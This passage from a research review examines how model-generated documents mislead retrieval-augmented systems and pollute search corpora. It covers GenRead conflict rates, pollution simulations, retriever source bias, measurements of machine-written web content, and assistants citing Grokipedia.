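A full GenRead system gives its reader more than two passages and trains it to use them. Zhang and colleagues, whose hand check of InstructGPT's passages found 48 wrong answers in 100, also studied such a reader, a 770-million-parameter Fusion-in-Decoder model trained with ten generated and ten retrieved passages per question. When asked who plays Charlotte in season 4 of the television series *The Strain*, it answered Alexandra Breckenridge, as a generated passage claimed, although a retrieved passage correctly named Rhona Mitra.

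To find out how often such conflicts do damage, they gave each question a conflict rate. If $N_A$ of the $N$ retrieved passages contain a correct answer string, and $M_A$ of the $M$ generated passages do, then

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{N_A\,(M - M_A)}{N\,M}$$

This rate is the share of all possible pairs in which the retrieved passage has the answer and the generated one doesn't. If eight of ten retrieved passages and three of ten generated ones contain the answer, the rate is 8 × 7 / 100, or 0.56. The table shows exact match on the development set of Natural Questions.

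| Conflict rate | Share of questions | Retrieved passages only | Generated passages added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 56.2% | 41.6 | 47.7 | +6.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 22.7% | 45.1 | 53.1 | +8.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 15.5% | 52.5 | 59.0 | +6.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.8% | 62.5 | 65.0 | +2.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 2.2% | 57.4 | 64.0 | +6.6 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.6% | 61.8 | 56.6 | −5.2 |

Adding generated passages helped in every group except the one with the most conflict. The overall gain was about 6.4 points, weighting each group by its share of the questions, and the high-conflict group lowered it by less than a tenth of a point. Zhang and colleagues also developed a method that pairs compatible passages before giving them to the reader. The method scored 61.0 in the high-conflict group, almost as high as retrieval alone.

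The last row is weak evidence by itself. It covers 1.6% of the nearly 9,000 development questions, or about 140, so a drop of 5.2 points is a net loss of about seven answers, which could be chance. A drop is still what one would expect, because the measure counts only conflicts in which retrieval has the answer. If only the generated passages have it, $N_A$ is zero and so is the conflict rate. The first row therefore includes questions whose answers appear only in the generated passages, which helps explain why retrieval alone does worst there.

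These results look much milder than those of Tan and colleagues, partly because they cover all questions instead of only the conflicts. Training may also have taught the reader when to discount generated passages, whereas GPT-4 and the others had no such training. But even for a trained reader, exact match falls in the last group, and a system's average score would hide that drop.

### Models that continue from their own mistakes

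In zero-shot GenRead, the same model writes the false document and then reads it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied a related problem, in which a model gives a wrong answer and then invents facts to support it. A different research group produced the conflict-rate table.

The study used 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number was prime, whether a series of flights connected two cities, and whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" before working anything out, then gave an explanation.

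For example, GPT-4 answered that a University of Pennsylvania graduate had represented New Hampshire, and named John P. Hale. When the researchers asked in a new session whether Hale had attended that university, it answered no and correctly named Bowdoin College. Across the three sets, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false supporting claims as false in this way, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. Zhang, Press and colleagues conclude that these errors came from staying consistent with an earlier mistake, not from missing knowledge.

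The recognition rates are probably somewhat too high because they count only false claims, so a model inclined to answer "no" would do well without knowing anything. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.9%, but these scores depended heavily on which word each model tended to start with, since the right answer was "yes" for every prime number question and "no" for every other question.

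The obvious remedy is to have the model write before it answers, as GenRead does. With the instruction "Let's think step by step", errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flights. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, the mistake began in its reasoning rather than its answer, with a claim that GPT-4 could recognise as false about 95% of the time when asked about it separately.

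GenRead's documents often state the answer in their first sentence, as the one about Karachi does. The rest of the document then has to fit that sentence, and the model is prompted to refer to the whole text when it answers. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the mechanism as association, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat the error. A document that names the wrong capital three times could therefore mislead the model more than one that names it once.

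Newer models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and false facts in that reasoning can do similar harm. Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly less often when its reasoning contained a false fact, even when they compared attempts at the same question.

For each question, they plotted the accuracy of attempts with a false fact against the accuracy of attempts with only true facts, then fitted a line across the questions. If false facts made no difference, the line should have a slope of 1, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86 on the two question sets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a question could qualify with as few as ten attempts of each kind, and random variation in the measured rates flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect.

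A second analysis gives a better idea of the size. The researchers calculated what accuracy would be if the model kept only certain attempts at each question:

| Attempts kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that mention facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that mention only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Requiring the facts to be correct added 1.1 and 1.4 points, far less than the 15 and 39 points that separate attempts with and without a false fact when all questions are pooled. The averages include many questions on which the choice of attempt changes nothing, so the effect on the remaining questions must be larger. Because nobody planted the false facts, they may have caused the wrong answers, or both may have come from the same gaps in the model's knowledge.

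Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of facts they had not stored. Reasoning helped most with rare facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least popular pages and 11.3 for the most popular. Writing a background document first may help in a similar way, and be worth the risk of error, when the model half remembers a fact. If the model never stored the fact, the extra text mostly gives it more room to invent.

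### Whether the preference persists

The models that Tan and colleagues tested are now far behind the best ones, and later studies disagree about the preference. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* that models do not generally prefer their own text when answering factual questions. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase human-written passages, then swapped in false answers to make false versions of both the originals and the paraphrases.

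When a human-written passage and a model-written one disagreed and only one was true, who had written the true one made almost no difference to how often the model followed it. GPT-3.5 followed the true passage on 70.3% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset when a human had written it and 70.9% when GPT-3.5 had. For Llama 2 70B, the rates were 81.4% and 81.0%.

Two features of the experiment could explain why its results were so different. The first is that a paraphrase keeps the content of a Wikipedia passage and isn't written to answer the question. When Chen, Jin and colleagues instead had the models write passages from the question and its correct answer, GPT-3.5 reported using the tailored passage over the human-written one 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on a second dataset, MS MARCO. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 38% and 57%. These figures come from 100 passages,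 all of them true, but the GPT-3.5 results suggest the same cause as the similarity test, which is that the model tends to favor a passage that closely fits the question.

The experiments also differ in where the errors came from. Chen, Jin and colleagues planted theirs, while the false documents in "Blinded by Generated Contexts" contained mistakes that a model had made when it tried to answer. A planted error may fit its passage badly or contradict something the reader model knows, whereas a model's own error is something it already finds probable. When GPT-3.5 had failed a question five times out of five without any passage, it picked the true passage only 58.6% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. GenRead's documents are also tailored to the question and contain errors that the model finds probable, so "Blinded by Generated Contexts", the less reassuring experiment,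 is closer to how GenRead works.

Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, tested newer but small open models, including Qwen 3.5 9B. They gave each model five Wikipedia pages per question, at least one of which contained the answer, and had larger models rewrite the pages in various ways. If models favoured machine wording in itself, the rewritten pages should have raised accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was 81.3% with the original pages and 81.2% with paraphrases by Llama 3.3 70B. For most of the models, accuracy depended on whether the rewritten pages still contained the answer. Models did not consistently do better with text written by a model from their own family.

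That experiment tests whether machine-written text is easier to use, not which text a reader model follows when two conflict. Ross and colleagues rewrote all five pages in the same way each time, so human and machine versions never appeared together. They describe the existing evidence on preference as mixed. Their results also show that real pages can mislead. Adding the original pages turned a right answer into a wrong one on 4% to 7% of questions, and a wrong answer into a right one on 33% to 45%.

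Outside factual questions, models seem to favour machine-written text when choosing between options. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines the results of an earlier experiment of this kind and reports that models share this preference, with no detectable extra preference for their own writing. If the same is true of factual passages, using a different model as the reader would not remove the problem. GPT-3.5's tendency to favour Llama's passages also suggests this.

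None of these studies repeats the test of Tan and colleagues on a leading model of 2026, so we don't know how strong the preference for false generated documents is today. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 examples of conflicting text, including misinformation and outdated statements, and found that all of them still had difficulty resolving the conflicts. They also found internal signs that the models detect a conflict even when they fail to resolve it.

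A reader model can only choose among the passages it receives. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes how neural retrievers can favour machine-written text. A search system may therefore leave out a true passage before the reader can compare it with a false one.

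## What happens when generated documents enter a search corpus: simulations

Researchers simulate corpus pollution by adding machine-written documents to a collection and comparing a system's answers before and after.

### One generated document per question

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* comes closest to testing GenRead itself. The researchers gave the GenRead prompt to text-davinci-003, InstructGPT's successor from late 2022, so any false documents it produced were unintentional.

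One question was how effective a Covid-19 vaccine had to be, at minimum, to satisfy Dr Anthony Fauci's hopes in June 2020. Fauci was then the US government's best-known adviser on infectious diseases. The correct answer is 70 to 75%. The model wrote in its document that 50% would satisfy him, called this a realistic goal, and gave the correct figure only as the ideal. The US Food and Drug Administration set 50% as its minimum for a vaccine that month, so the model may have substituted that figure for Fauci's.

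Pan and colleagues collected one document for each of 1,500 questions from Natural Questions and 1,534 questions about Covid news from 2020. They cut the documents into 100-word passages and added them to the collections that the question-answering systems searched. This added about 4,100 passages (0.02%) to the 21 million in the Wikipedia collection and about 4,500 (0.1%) to the 3.3 million in the news collection.

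The researchers tested four systems, pairing each of two retrievers (DPR and BM25) with each of two readers (Fusion-in-Decoder and GPT-3.5). Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) read 100 passages per question, while GPT-3.5, which had also written the generated documents, read ten. The table shows exact match before and after the researchers added those documents.

| System | Natural Questions, before | After | Relative change | Covid news, before | After | Relative change |
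|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 49.73 | 47.40 | −5% | 23.60 | 20.14 | −15% |
| BM25 + FiD | 41.20 | 39.27 | −5% | 29.01 | 18.93 | −35% |
| DPR + GPT-3.5 | 37.13 | 35.07 | −6% | 20.47 | 16.75 | −18% |
| BM25 + GPT-3.5 | 28.20 | 28.33 | 0% | 32.59 | 19.80 | −39% |

On Natural Questions, the best system answered 35 fewer of the 1,500 questions correctly, and the weakest answered two more correctly. On Covid news, BM25 with GPT-3.5 answered 196 fewer of the 1,534 questions correctly.

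The paper also tested three settings in which the researchers chose a false answer in advance and had the model argue for it, edit it into a real article or restate it in ten different ways. The loss of up to 87% reported in the abstract came from the restatements, so it doesn't measure the effect of hallucination.

### Why news questions suffered more

Generated passages reached the reader often, given how few there were. On Natural Questions, at least one appeared in the top ten for 63.1% of questions with DPR and 57.9% with BM25. On Covid news, the rates were 25.5% and 49.3%. DPR lost more accuracy on the news, even though it retrieved generated passages much less often there.

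A retrieved passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one or do the opposite. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the reader receives a generated passage. Among those questions, let $h$ be the share whose answers go from right to wrong and $g$ the share whose answers go from wrong to right. The overall loss is then

$$\text{loss} = r\,(h - g)$$

Since GPT-3.5 read exactly ten passages, the top-ten rates give $r$ directly. If a question had no generated passage in its top ten, GPT-3.5's input was unchanged. Dividing the overall loss by $r$ therefore gives the net loss among the questions the new passages could affect.

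| Retriever, with GPT-3.5 as reader | Generated passage in top ten ($r$) | Loss over all questions, in points | Net loss among affected questions ($h - g$), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, Natural Questions | 63.1% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| BM25, Natural Questions | 57.9% | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| DPR, Covid news | 25.5% | 3.7 | 14.6 |
| BM25, Covid news | 49.3% | 12.8 | 26.0 |

By this measure, a generated passage was at least four times as damaging on a news question as on an encyclopedic one. Even before the pollution, systems using DPR scored lower on the news than those using BM25, so DPR may have been poor at finding relevant news of any kind. Its low rate of 25.5% on the news is therefore probably not evidence that it selected passages well.

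Pan and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. One is that the news collection contained less evidence for the right answers. With DPR, the top 100 passages included a correct answer for 82.7% of Natural Questions but only 57.8% of the news questions. The average rank of the first passage with the answer was also lower, at about 18 instead of 8, so a reader model given only ten passages would often miss it.

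The other reason is that the generator probably knew less about the news. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's training relied heavily on Wikipedia, which would make its documents on encyclopedic topics more accurate.

The settings with deliberate falsehoods help to roughly separate the two explanations, because the generator's knowledge matters less when someone supplies the false answer. Documents arguing for a chosen falsehood caused relative losses two to three times as large on the news set as on Natural Questions, which fits the explanation that the news collection had less evidence to counter them. With accidental errors, the relative losses were at least three times as large on the news set in every system, so the generator's ignorance probably contributed too. However, the evidence isn't entirely consistent, because falsehoods edited into real articles did about equal damage on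 both sets.

### What the pollution experiment leaves open

Pan and colleagues don't report how many of the accidental documents were false. When Zhang and colleagues checked InstructGPT's passages for Natural Questions by hand, the passages gave right and wrong answers about equally often. If the proportions were similar here, nearly half the added documents on encyclopedic questions were helpful. The 5% loss would then be the net effect of adding true and false documents, and the false ones alone would have done more damage. Separating the true documents from the false ones would have shown how much more.

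The documents also differed in length between settings. On Natural Questions, the ordinary request produced about 2.7 passages per question, while the request to argue for a false answer produced about 1.1. A longer document has more chances to appear in the results, which may partly explain why passages from the ordinary request reached BM25's top ten for 58% of these questions, while passages from the other request did so for only 29%.

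Each document answered a test question exactly as worded, which makes it unusually easy to retrieve. Most machine-written pages on the web will match a user's question less closely. The retrieval rates therefore estimate how often such a page is retrieved once someone has published one on exactly what the user wants to know.

The 0.02% figure understates the pollution, because a generated passage has to outrank only the passages on the same subject. DPR's top 100 mentioned the correct answer just 17 times on average, so two or three generated passages can matter a great deal, even in a corpus of 21 million.

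The generator and the readers are now old. A better generator would write fewer false documents and more true ones, which could turn the small loss on encyclopedic questions into a gain. The effect on news questions is harder to predict because much news is more recent than a model's training data.

### Whether retrievers favour machine-written text

Generated passages might rank highly because they answer the question directly or because a machine wrote them. To isolate the effect of machine writing, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite about 110,000 human-written Wikipedia documents from Natural Questions and about 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. They did not give the model the questions, so it couldn't tailor the text to them. Annotators checked 50 pairs from each collection and judged the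 two versions equally relevant in 98% and 100% of cases.

The researchers then mixed the versions and ran the retrievers. The table shows how often the top result for a Natural Questions query was the human version of the relevant document and how often it was the machine version. For the remaining queries, the top result was another document.

| Retriever | Method | Human version first | Machine version first |
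|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Word matching | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| BM25 | Word matching | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| ANCE | Neural | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| BERM | Neural | 18.6% | 31.6% |
| TAS-B | Neural | 25.7% | 27.6% |
| Contriever | Neural | 25.9% | 32.5% |

All four neural retrievers favoured the machine version, a tendency that Dai and colleagues call source bias. Re-rankers, which reorder the first set of results, showed a stronger bias. On the scientific abstracts, the re-ranker monoT5 put the machine version first for 39.7% of queries and the human version first for 19.7%.

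The word-matching retrievers usually showed the opposite preference. But when ChatGPT rather than Llama 2 rewrote the abstracts, BM25 ranked the two versions first equally often. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes such retrievers' preferences as varying.

Dai and colleagues suggest that machine-written text concentrates on a subject's main points and is more predictable. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, was lower than that of the human originals. Neural retrievers are built on language models, so they may match predictable text to a question more easily. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a causal account in *Perplexity Trap*, arguing that retrievers overrate documents with low perplexity.

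Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, challenge both the generality of the bias and this explanation. They reproduced the original result but noticed that all four neural retrievers had trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. So they tested retrievers before and after this training. They measured the preference as

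$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{H - L}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H + L)} \times 100\%$$

where $H$ is the retriever's score on the human versions and $L$ its score on the machine versions. A positive value means that it favours human text. The table shows the results for Contriever on Natural Questions, counting only the top result.

| Contriever's training | Relative Δ |
|---|---|
| Unsupervised stage only | +17.7 |
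| Then MS MARCO | −22.6 |
| Or then Natural Questions with human passages | +96.4 |
| Or then Natural Questions with machine rewrites | −49.7 |

The same retriever can therefore favour either kind of text, depending on its training examples. The +96.4 may be partly due to familiarity, since the training and test questions draw on the same collection of human passages.

Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, but their results contain exceptions. On Natural Questions, two other retrievers strongly favoured machine text before this training (−95.6 and −91.3) and were close to neutral afterwards (+7.4 and −5.3).

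They also tested whether a retriever gives a higher score to whichever of two matching passages has lower perplexity (is more predictable) under its own network. If perplexity explained the bias, this should happen much more than half the time. It happened about half the time or less, and only 42.2% of the time for the unsupervised Contriever on the scientific abstracts.

A larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, supports the idea that training causes the bias. It tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every collection, although nine of the 70 differences were small enough to be due to chance. The other eight, trained on broader data or without labels, showed mixed preferences.

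The study attributes the bias to the training examples. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more predictable and to use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to score these features highly can also favor machine text. Perplexity, which measures predictability, is therefore part of the explanation again, but its correlation with retrieval scores was very weak, between −0.02 and −0.03.

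The preference is also fairly small when the two versions have the same meaning. When machine text made up half of the Natural Questions collection, the five retrievers gave it about 52% to 55% of the top five places, with higher ranks counting for more. Directness probably matters more than this preference for GenRead's documents. BM25 slightly favoured human text in the rewriting experiment on Natural Questions, yet it put Pan and colleagues' generated passages in the top ten for more than half of the questions. Retrievers with no source bias would probably still retrieve many of them.

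### Repeated rounds of writing and indexing

Once generated documents are in a collection, other systems can read them and publish new text based on them. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated this loop with 200 questions from each of four sets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA:

1. Five models from 2023, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, each wrote a document on every question without searching, and the researchers added these to the collection.
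2. A retriever fetched five passages for each question from the enlarged collection.
3. Each model wrote an answer using those passages.
4. The researchers removed telltale phrases such as "As an AI language model" and added the answers to the collection.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 until they had completed ten rounds.

In the first round, generated documents took between 20% and 88% of the top five places, depending on the retriever and the questions. They often improved the search results. On TriviaQA, the share of questions for which BM25's top five contained a correct answer rose from 62.5% to 82.0%.

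The benefit to retrieval didn't last, and this measure fell between the first and last rounds by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity. The models' answers stayed about as accurate, which seems odd if they were reading worse passages.

The passages retrieved for each question became more uniform. Early on, the top five typically mixed right and wrong answers. By the tenth round, nearly all of a question's passages contained the right answer when the models answered it correctly, and almost none did when they answered it wrongly. The correct passages that disappeared came from questions the models were already getting wrong, so losing them lowered the retrieval score but not the answer score.

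Between later rounds, the answers to fewer than 1% of questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. But average accuracy can stay stable while mistakes become harder to correct. Human-written passages with the right answer fell in the rankings, so both the models and anyone reading the search results were less likely to find them.

Chen, He and colleagues also report that human text fell below 10% of the top 50 results. The simulation's design makes this less surprising. Five models each added one text per question in each of ten rounds, producing 50 texts per question, enough to fill the top 50. The simulation also added no new human text and ranked documents only by their content, while web search engines can also use signals such as links from trusted sites.

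In a second version, the researchers used stronger models as the rounds went on, starting with one of 0.5 billion parameters and ending with a group that included GPT-3.5. With BM25 on Natural Questions, answer accuracy rose from 29.5% to 33.7%. But even with the stronger models, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top 20 search results fell from 68.5% to 47.5%, and the share of human-written text in the top five fell from 77.7% to 5.8%.

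The loop doesn't necessarily multiply errors. When the researchers started it with deliberately false documents, the number of correct answers rose slightly over the rounds, perhaps because the models knew some of the answers or found true human-written passages early on. On Natural Questions and PopQA, though, the planted answers still outnumbered the correct ones.

### Simulations with newer models

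Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* that machine-written text can take over search results without lowering accuracy. The researchers, from the South Korean search company NAVER, collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 queries. They had GPT-5-nano, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, write 20 articles per query in the style of a content farm, a site that mass-produces pages to attract search traffic. They added these articles one at a time and measured the results with two rankers, BM25 and GPT-5-nano.

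| Machine share of collection | Machine share of top ten, BM25 | Answers correct, BM25 | Machine share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Answers correct, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 67.7% | 80.0% | 70.2% |

GPT-5-nano wrote each of these articles by combining some of the original web pages, whereas GenRead's documents come from the model's memory. A larger model checked the documents against reference answers and judged 66.8% of the articles correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. The articles may therefore have deserved some of their success in the rankings, although the prompt also told GPT-5-nano to include distinctive keywords from the originals.

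The experiment shows that the amount of machine text in search results is a poor measure of harm. However, the results do become less independent of one another, because the articles rearrange the same ten pages and would tend to repeat any error those pages share.

Yu, Kim and Kim also tested articles with deliberately altered facts. With BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. GPT-5-nano, used as a ranker, kept nearly all of these articles out of the top ten. This result offers some reassurance about crude falsehoods, but it doesn't show that a ranker would also reject accidental errors.

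In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), of the marketing firm Graphite, studied what happens when a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. They chose questions with no single right answer, such as who the best Twitch streamers are. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from a set of web pages. Another prompt expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which became sources for the next round.

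They ran three versions of the simulation, each with different assumptions about search:

- In one, the model's articles replaced all the original pages at once.
- In another, one article replaced one original page per round, so the originals disappeared gradually.
- In the most realistic version, the articles joined a pool that still contained every original page, and a search tool chose what the model read.

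Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment, 22% of pairs of answers were paraphrases at the start and 89% at the end. The answers didn't converge like this in control runs without the model's own articles. A single article written by the model could be enough to start the convergence, partly because the models cited their own text disproportionately often.

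None of the three versions added new human-written pages over time, though doing so would probably slow the process. The first two also assumed that search would always find the model's articles.

Chance strongly influenced which answer survived. In the Twitch example, GPT-5.2 initially gave ten different answers from the same pages. After five rounds, every answer named exactly the same streamers, including one who had appeared in only half of the original answers. In nine runs of the simulation, different streamers survived each time.

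Druck and Smith left out factual questions because they thought a model already answers them correctly every time. That isn't true of facts the model hasn't learned, such as the birthday for which DeepSeek-V3 made up three different dates. If someone published one of those dates and the model later retrieved it, the model might give that date every time, and inconsistent answers would no longer reveal that it was made up.

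## Machine-written errors in real sources: observations of the web

Corpus pollution does harm outside a simulation only if a model writes something false, someone publishes it, and a search tool or a reader finds and repeats it. Researchers and journalists have found evidence of each step on the real web but have seldom traced one falsehood through all three.

### How much of the web is machine-written

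*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

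Programs that detect machine-written text miss some of it and also flag some human writing. To measure false positives, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on web pages from before 2022, almost none of which were written by language models. One detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language, although its cutoff was meant to give a false positive rate of 1%. The false positives clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them.

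Such errors can be corrected for. If a detector flags a share $f$ of all pages, wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of human-written pages and catches a share $s$ of machine-written ones, the true machine-written share $p$ is

$$p = \frac{f - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version, with different error rates for different kinds of page.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and detector for the Pew Research Center. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues found 32.8% for English-only pages a month later. The Pew figure is uncorrected, but that explains little of the gap. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a catch rate of 72%, which Open Pangram reached on one benchmark, the formula raises 10% to about 13%.

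Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of pages and the cutoff. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages that had fewer than 500 characters of main text or that they couldn't read, which removed 42% of the archive. Pew's lower false-positive rate also suggests a stricter cutoff, which would miss more machine-written text. The two studies used the same detector and still differed threefold, which is a good reason not to rely on any single figure.

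Both estimates include pages that are many years old. Other studies cover only new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of new websites, and *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) covers new Wikipedia articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from Graphite, the marketing firm behind the "RAG Collapse" simulations, covers new online articles.

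| Study | Sample | Detector | False-positive rate | Machine-written or machine-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019 to 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | 4.5% on English pages, 28.5% on bilingual ones (Open Pangram) | 24% of pages, August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021 to 2026 | Open Pangram | About 1% | 10% of pages, July 2026; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
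| Dolezal and colleagues | About 10,000 web addresses a month, 2022 to 2025 | Pangram v3 | None in tests on texts of more than 50 words | 35% of new websites, mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles, 2020 to 2026 | Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 1.4% to 1.8% | 50% of new articles, early 2026 |
| Brooks and colleagues | New Wikipedia articles | GPTZero and Binoculars | Set to 1% | Over 5% of new English articles, 2024 |

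The 35% in the second row is less representative than it looks, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology. Graphite's figure for the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, but the share among all articles can still rise. If half of all new articles are machine-written, that share will keep growing as they are added to the older, mostly human-written ones.

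Detectors also disagree about individual texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found AI use in about 9% of them. When the researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written, it labelled 108 of them human-written.

These percentages measure how many pages detectors flag as machine-written, not how many are false. Detectors respond to how a text is written, so they can flag a true description of a hair salon that the owner had a chatbot tidy up, and they should pass a false one that the owner typed. The figures therefore only set an upper limit on how much of the web could contain errors from a model. They also vary by type of site, which helps in deciding where to look for those errors. Visokay and colleagues found machine text on 27.5% of pages from the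 sites with the fewest important links to them, 11.6% of pages from the most prominent sites and 5.8% of pages on .gov addresses.

### Encyclopedias written by language models

Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is the best-known reference work written by a model. xAI's Grok model writes and revises the articles and chooses their citations, and readers can only suggest corrections (*Epistemic Substitution*, 2025).

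*What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles collected were adapted from Wikipedia under Wikipedia's licence, and that these were on average 90% similar to the originals. Errors in those articles may therefore come from Wikipedia. Some Grokipedia articles also cite Grok's conversations with users, so the model's earlier answers can become sources for its own encyclopedia entries.

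*LLMpedia* (2026) describes something closer to GenRead, an encyclopedia that a model wrote from its parametric knowledge. The researchers split articles from it and from Grokipedia into single factual claims and checked each one. Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, but its rate of false claims was more than twice as high. Its share of true claims was 6.9 points lower when checked against Wikipedia and 2.9 points lower when checked against the wider web.

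The result is surprising, since Grokipedia can draw on sources and LLMpedia's model could not. It comes from LLMpedia's own developers. Checking against Wikipedia may also penalise an encyclopedia that departs from Wikipedia on purpose, which could be why the gap narrowed when articles were checked against the wider web. A model writing from memory may also keep to safer claims. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an article with many citations is more accurate than one without them.

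A year after Grokipedia launched, the journalist Bill Adair, founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, looked up its articles about himself. Adair (2026) titled his account *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, but he credits the site with finding details in obscure corners of the internet. Corrections have been slow. Antipov (2026), in *Grokipedia Маска тихо сломалась*, reported in August that 13,000 edits were waiting and that AI services were still using the site, although it had not been updated for about three months. Without updates, invented facts stay in the articles and other facts become outdated.

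### AI assistants that cite machine-written pages

When an assistant answers from a web page that another model wrote, the process resembles GenRead, except that the generated document is published before it is read. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected 26,266 cited sources. They could extract text from 19,154 of these, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

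| Assistant | Cited sources classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

In the researchers' tests, Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 machine-written texts. It did worse on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If all 105 articles were machine-written, Pangram missed 31.4% of them. The true share of machine-written sources may therefore be higher than 16%.

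It's hard to say whether 16% is high, because it is above Pew's figure for English pages but well below that of Visokay and colleagues. The audit therefore can't show whether assistants favour machine-written pages, as some retrievers do in experiments. Of these sources, 97.1% came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. The researchers checked 200 of the pages for a statement that AI had been used and found none.

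One cited site, factually.co, closely resembles GenRead. It calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and admits on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard." The assistants cited 28 of its machine-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether these or any other cited pages were true, so the audit shows that assistants cite machine-written pages, but not whether errors reach their answers that way.

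A Guardian test of ChatGPT comes closer to a complete case. *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, a Guardian report reprinted by Ammon News, describes how GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. Some of the questions were about Sir Richard Evans, the historian who was an expert witness against the Holocaust denier David Irving in Irving's libel case. The Guardian reported that ChatGPT, citing Grokipedia, repeated details about Evans's work on the trial that the newspaper had already debunked. A model had written the false details, a company had published them in an encyclopedia entry, and a different company's model had found and repeated them.

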